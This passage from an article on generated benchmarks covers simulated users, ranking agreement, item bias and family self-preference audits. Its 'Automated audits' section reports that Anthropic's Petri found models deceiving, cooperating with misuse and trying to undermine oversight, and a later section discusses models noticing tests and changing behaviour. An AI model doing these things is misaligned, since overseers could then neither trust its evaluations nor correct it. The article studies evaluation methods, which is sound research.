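| *ProactBench* | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Grader |
| *Claw-Eval* (Ye and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User and grader together |
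| *KlinikeBench* (Fang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini itself, GPT-6 Astra | User and grader separately |

*KlinikeBench* checks this more directly. Fang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and tested eight candidates on 50 tasks, with 11 different models playing the patient. GPT-6 Astra was the sole leader only with GPT-5.4-mini, the patient model used in the main evaluation. With the other ten, it tied for first or ranked behind a Claude or Grok model, although the broad order of the candidates changed little.

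The paper doesn't report a test for family effects, but we can do a rough one with its scores. We take each family's average lead over the other candidates when a relative played the patient, and subtract its average lead when an unrelated model did. The result is about +6 percentage points for Grok, +1 for Claude, −1 for GPT and −3 for Gemini, so there is no consistent advantage. The scores are also noisy, which could easily hide a family effect of a few points. Claude Opus 5 scored 24 percent in one experiment and 34 percent in another, even though GPT-5.4-mini was the patient and judge in both.

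### Automated audits

AI companies also use this kind of loop to look for harmful behaviour. Anthropic launched its tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short instruction about what to investigate. Anthropic says an auditor model then invents the situation, writes to the candidate, makes up tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts. In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions and found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. A companion tool, Bloom, examines specific behaviours in more depth, according to IT Brief Australia.

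An auditor that adapts to each candidate is good at finding problems, but it makes candidates harder to compare because it may test one more severely than another. The auditor and the judge are separate from the model being tested, but if one Claude model audits another, it might not test for a fault they share.

The best auditor also isn't necessarily the most realistic user. *CuBEs* (2026) compared seven models as auditors by how strongly they brought out certain behaviours in three candidates. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, but the builders chose Gemini 3 Flash because it did about as well at a lower cost. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge in this comparison.

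### Can a candidate tell that it is being tested?

IT Brief Australia describes a long-standing worry that models may notice signs of a test and change their behaviour. Models may be able to notice such signs, since Claude Opus 4.6 was better than people at picking out the human in the Turing-test transcripts that Hager and colleagues used. But Claude was told to find the human and had two conversations to compare, while a model being tested sees only its own conversation and may never consider whether the user is simulated.

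The changes in behaviour that *PRISM-X* found don't prove that candidates recognised the simulated users. A candidate might give a more opinionated reply because a simulated user asked a more opinionated question, and it would reply the same way to a person who asked that question. To separate the two explanations, researchers could match simulated and human messages for content and style, then check whether the candidate still behaves differently and whether it suspects a test.

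## How far can a ranking from a generated benchmark be trusted?

Generated benchmarks are usually good at separating strong models from weak ones, but much less reliable at ordering models of similar ability. Builders often defend a generated benchmark by showing that it correlates highly with a trusted one, but that correlation can be close to 1 even if the top of the ranking is wrong.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

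*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of check benchmark agreement testing. The builder correlates the same models' scores or ranks on the new benchmark and an established one. Builders treat high agreement as evidence that the new benchmark measures what the old one does. If they claim to measure something new, they look for low agreement.

In this invented example, eight models take a human-made test and a generated one:

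| Model | Human-made test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 84 |
| Q | 89 | 85 |
| R | 88 | 86 |
| S | 70 | 69 |
| T | 58 | 55 |
| U | 45 | 47 |
| V | 33 | 30 |
| W | 20 | 24 |

The generated test puts the top three models in reverse order, even though Pearson's correlation across all the models is 0.996, Spearman's is 0.90 and Kendall's is 0.79. For those three alone, all the correlations are −1. The overall correlations are still high because the weaker models are so far apart that almost any sensible test would order them correctly.

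Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 40 real benchmarks, which agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on models picked at random, especially in small groups. The top three models almost never matched across benchmarks. Some of this disagreement is noise, since a benchmark that can't reliably separate its own top three can't reliably agree with another benchmark about them.

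Measured agreement between benchmarks also depends on the reference benchmark, the models compared and the correlation coefficient, which builders often choose arbitrarily. AlpacaEval 2.0 had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although many researchers would accept either as a reference. The correlation between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were included. Pearson's correlation was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's, so a builder who counts 0.8 as high agreement should say which coefficient they used.

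Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, combining several reference benchmarks, and reporting agreement separately for groups of closely ranked models. They also replace the fixed threshold with a test of whether the new benchmark agrees with the reference about as well as other established benchmarks do. Together, their recommendations cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

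Even reliable agreement between two tests' rankings doesn't prove that the tests measure the same thing, because strong models tend to be good at many tasks. The 26 models tested on DialogBench include both GPT-4 and small models that sometimes scored below chance. An arithmetic test would probably rank many of them in a similar order, even though it doesn't measure conversational ability.

### Agreement with human-made tests

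Generated tests usually reproduce the ranking of models better than their scores. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) used six models to generate versions of six existing datasets, with a few real examples as a guide. They then tested the same six models on both the real and generated versions.

Results were best for intent detection, or working out what a user wants from a single request. When Maheshwari and colleagues averaged the results from the six generators, the Spearman correlation with the real test was 0.94 on both intent datasets. But on one of them, a model's score on the generated test typically differed from its real score by about 24 points out of 100. For finding names and places in text, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.77 when a model had to mark the exact words, and fell to 0.60 and 0.20 when partial matches counted.

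Intent classification is also one of DialogBench's tasks, but DialogBench uses whole conversations and gave GPT-4 no real examples to follow. The experiment also has only six models, so a Spearman correlation of 0.83, which was a common result, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports a similar difference between ranks and scores on a much larger collection of 62,899 documents written by 25 language models. The candidates were mostly embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. The candidates' rankings carried over fairly well to human-written books and library records, but their scores did not.

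For chatbot prompts, the best comparison is with human votes. In English, the ranking from Pombal and colleagues' generated prompts agreed with Chatbot Arena on 198 of 231 pairs of models (85.7 percent), a Kendall correlation of 0.71. Averaging models' scores on existing multiple-choice benchmarks gave 82.7 percent agreement, and averaging their ranks gave 88.7 percent. In French and Korean, the generated prompts had higher agreement than either average. A generated test can therefore predict human votes about as well as a collection of established tests.

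The percentage doesn't show which 33 pairs the benchmark got wrong. If they are scattered pairs of nearly tied models, the errors matter little. In the worst case, all 33 are among the 36 pairs formed by the top nine models, and the order at the top is almost completely backward.

Small differences in agreement also mean little when there are few models. The slight lead of the French generated prompts over the translated Arena-Hard prompts is consistent with ordering 56 of 66 model pairs correctly instead of 55, a difference of one pair.

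Giving the generator a source text may make the benchmark's ranking more reliable. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had several models write questions from the passages behind 12 existing datasets. When they mixed the models' questions, the Spearman correlation with the original questions was 0.91, although the Pearson correlation between scores was only 0.74. Mixing generators also improved agreement in *SILENCER*. But Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in Majurski and Matuszek's comparison to make sense without the passage, and had to supply wrong options for the multiple-choice version. This probably made the two tests more alike.

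A generated test can also follow all the guidelines and still be a poor substitute for the original. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two difficult reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After many rounds of prompt revision, 72.8 percent of the generated negation questions and 88.7 percent of the generated quantity questions met the original guidelines.

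Gill and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo make small changes to the passages and questions, to test whether a candidate notices when the right answer changes. Language researchers generally thought that these edits followed the guidelines better than edits written by people. Yet candidates found the generated edits easier, and the two versions ranked the candidates differently. The difference was clearest when a candidate had to get every variant of a question right to earn credit. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated edits followed the guidelines better because they were simpler. A builder who only checks whether items are valid would not notice that they are easier or that they change the ranking.

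### Results closer to dialogue

There is less evidence on conversation, and some of it is discouraging. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied assistants that look up passages in a set of documents before answering a question. In two of its four datasets, the human questions came from real users of a software company's assistants. GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions for each dataset.

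The generated questions were fairly good at ranking four versions of an assistant that retrieved different amounts of text. When answers were scored by how closely their wording matched a reference answer, the average Kendall correlation with the ranking from human-written questions was 0.84. When Van Elburg and colleagues instead changed the language model that wrote the answers, the two sets of questions often produced different rankings, and some correlations were close to zero or negative.

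They suggest two reasons why the comparison between models failed. Real users asked vaguer questions, while GPT-4o's were specific and easier, which may matter more for some models than for others. GPT-4o was also one of the five models compared, so its questions may have suited its own style. Neither reason would have much effect in the first experiment, where the same model wrote every answer. The experiments also compared very few systems. With four assistants, a single reversed pair lowers Kendall's correlation from 1 to 0.67. Still, a leaderboard compares different models, which is the kind of comparison that failed.

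*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) evaluates multi-turn conversations in European languages. Its ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with the ranking from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and 0.00 with the ranking from BrowseComp, a test of web research. We would hope for this pattern from a test of conversation, but only five models were available for the comparison, and a random order would reach 0.60 or more about 12 percent of the time. The paper calls the figures descriptive.

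More is known about whether a dialogue ranking stays the same under different judges. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, three judge models produced almost identical rankings, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.98 between them, and GPT-5.5 came first under each. But one candidate's score varied by 8.7 points between judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each candidate's ability, judges scored models from their own family only 0.4 points higher, which could be chance. This is good evidence that the choice of judge had little effect on the ranking. It doesn't show whether people would rank the models the same way, or whether the ranking would hold on another set of dialogues.

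### Near ties in ordinary benchmarks

The ranking of closely matched models can depend on the choice of items even if none of the models helped write them. One reason is differential item functioning (DIF), a concept from educational testing. An item has DIF in favour of a model family if that family's members do better on it than equally able models from other families.

Suppose two model families are equally good at following conversations, but one item depends on knowing that "I'll let you get on" is a polite way to end a phone call. The family trained on more phone transcripts may do better on this item, which would be differential item functioning (DIF). If a family does better on every item because its models are stronger, that isn't DIF.

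Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much this matters. They extended item response theory to several abilities at once and wrote the chance that a model answers an item correctly as

P = σ(η + b + δ)

Here η reflects how well the model's abilities suit the item, b is how easy the item is, and δ is the extra advantage or disadvantage from the model's family. If η + b is 0 and δ is 0.4 for one family and −0.4 for another, equally able models from the two families have about 60 and 40 percent chances of success.

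They applied this to thousands of models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families:

1. They split the models into two groups by owner, so that no owner's models helped choose the items that would later rank them.
2. In one group, they measured each item's DIF as the gap between the most and least favoured families. Within each subject and difficulty level, they kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps.
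3. They scored the other group's models on those items, with weights that preserved the original mix of subjects and difficulty. Then they swapped the groups.
4. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same size and mix.

The next table shows how closely the full and low-DIF rankings agreed, and how often models in a near tie swapped order. A near tie is a pair of models from different families and owners that scored within one point of each other on the full benchmark.

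| Benchmark | Kendall correlation, full and low-DIF rankings | Near ties reversed, low-DIF items | Near ties reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings barely changed, and at most 4.2 percent of all pairs from different families reversed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of near ties reversed, far more than with random items. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point was only slightly more likely to hold than to reverse when the items changed. On WinoGrande, low-DIF items made no difference, but halving the test reversed about a third of the near ties.

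No family gained on every benchmark, so the original tests weren't consistently unfair to any one family. Family differences explain only part of the result, because nearly tied models from the same family swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than they did with random items. A second way of adjusting for ability gave the same pattern, but the effect was smaller on most of the benchmarks.

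The low-DIF items don't necessarily make a better test either. A model family may do well on certain items because of a real skill that the statistical model doesn't account for, and removing those items would hide that skill. Zheng and Yang therefore present their method as a check on close rankings, not as a reason to delete items.

These are ordinary benchmarks with mostly human-written questions, although language models supplied some of the wrong options. The reversals therefore give a baseline for how uncertain near ties are before any self-bias is added. In such benchmarks, items that favour one model family may partly offset items that favour another, but if a single model writes every item, its habits could make many of them favour the same family.

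On DialogBench, the order of models with close scores, such as Baichuan2-13B-Chat and InternLM-Chat-7B, therefore means very little. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is much less likely to depend on which items were selected, but GPT-4 wrote all of them.

### Having every family write a test

If several model families each write a test and take all of them, a builder can estimate how much each one gains from its own. In this invented example, families A, B and C each have one candidate:

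| Test written by | A's score | B's score | C's score | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 78 | 72 | 78.0 |
| B | 79 | 82 | 71 | 77.3 |
| C | 77 | 75 | 76 | 76.0 |
| Candidate average | 80.0 | 78.3 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

Each test gives a different order. A leads on its own test and on C's, B leads on its own, and C beats B only on the test that C wrote. To separate this home advantage from the difficulty of the test and the strength of the candidate, the builder calculates

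score − test average − candidate average + overall average

For A, this is 84 − 78.0 − 80.0 + 77.1 = 3.1 points. For B and C, it is 3.4 and 4.1.

These figures are too low, because a family's high score on its own test also raises the averages that the formula subtracts. Using only the scores on other families' tests avoids this problem. On C's test, A beats B by 2 points, and B scored 78 on A's test, so we would expect A to score 80 on its own test. It scored 84, an advantage of 4 points. The same reasoning gives 5 points for B and 7 for C. The simpler formula still shows which families gain from their own tests, but it understates C's gain by almost half.

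The next step is to rank the families by their average scores on the tests they didn't write, which are 78 for A, 76.5 for B and 71.5 for C. Each average comes from a different pair of tests, so differences in difficulty could distort the ranking. A builder can check the order by comparing each pair of families on the test that the third one wrote. A beats B 77 to 75, A beats C 79 to 71, and B beats C 78 to 72, so the order holds.

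Maheshwari and colleagues used a version of this audit on their six models. Their bias factor is how far a model scores above the average on its own test, minus how far it scores above the average on the other tests. For the invented scores, it would be 4.7, 5.2 and 6.2 points. Their results hardly support their conclusion that smaller models generally favour themselves more than larger ones do.

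The reported average bias factor for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is actually the sum of its six results. The true average is about −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama's. GPT-4o also had a higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini. Only in the Mixtral pair did the larger model have the lower bias factor, and more than half of the smaller Mixtral's bias comes from a single dataset.

The audit works best if the authors differ only in how they write. Bommarito gave every author the same specifications for subject, audience, style and length, which prevents a model from defaulting to subjects it handles well.

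*Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of generated patient records, keeps the answers fixed too. It compares the rankings of four candidates before and after a second model rewrites the records without changing the medical facts. The order was the same or nearly the same on three of four tasks. On the fourth, finding relevant records, the Spearman correlation was −0.40, but the candidates' scores were close together. The paper concludes that the benchmark doesn't favour the model family that wrote the original records. This design could work for dialogue if the rewriting doesn't change a speaker's mood or intention. However, it tests only the effect of wording, because the facts and answers stay the same.

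A crossed audit needs many items. With 500 items per test, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Each home advantage combines several scores, so its standard error could be nearly 3 points. A's advantage of 4 points could therefore be due to chance.

The audit can also mislead if B trained on A's outputs. B may then score higher on A's test as well as its own, and the audit would count some of that gain as general strength. Three families are too few to separate the two, because the nine scores have to determine eight unknowns: the difficulty of the tests, the relative strength of the candidates and the three home advantages. More families would help, especially some with no known tie to the others.

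The audit doesn't detect habits that all three models share. If A, B and C make the same mistakes in their answer keys, all three gain points on all three tests, and the tests merely look easier in the audit. A fourth model family that answers those questions correctly would lose points on every test. Similarly, if all three write polite speakers who state everything in full, none of the tests would show which candidate copes best with a rude or vague person. To find such gaps, the builder needs at least one set of conversations and answers from people.
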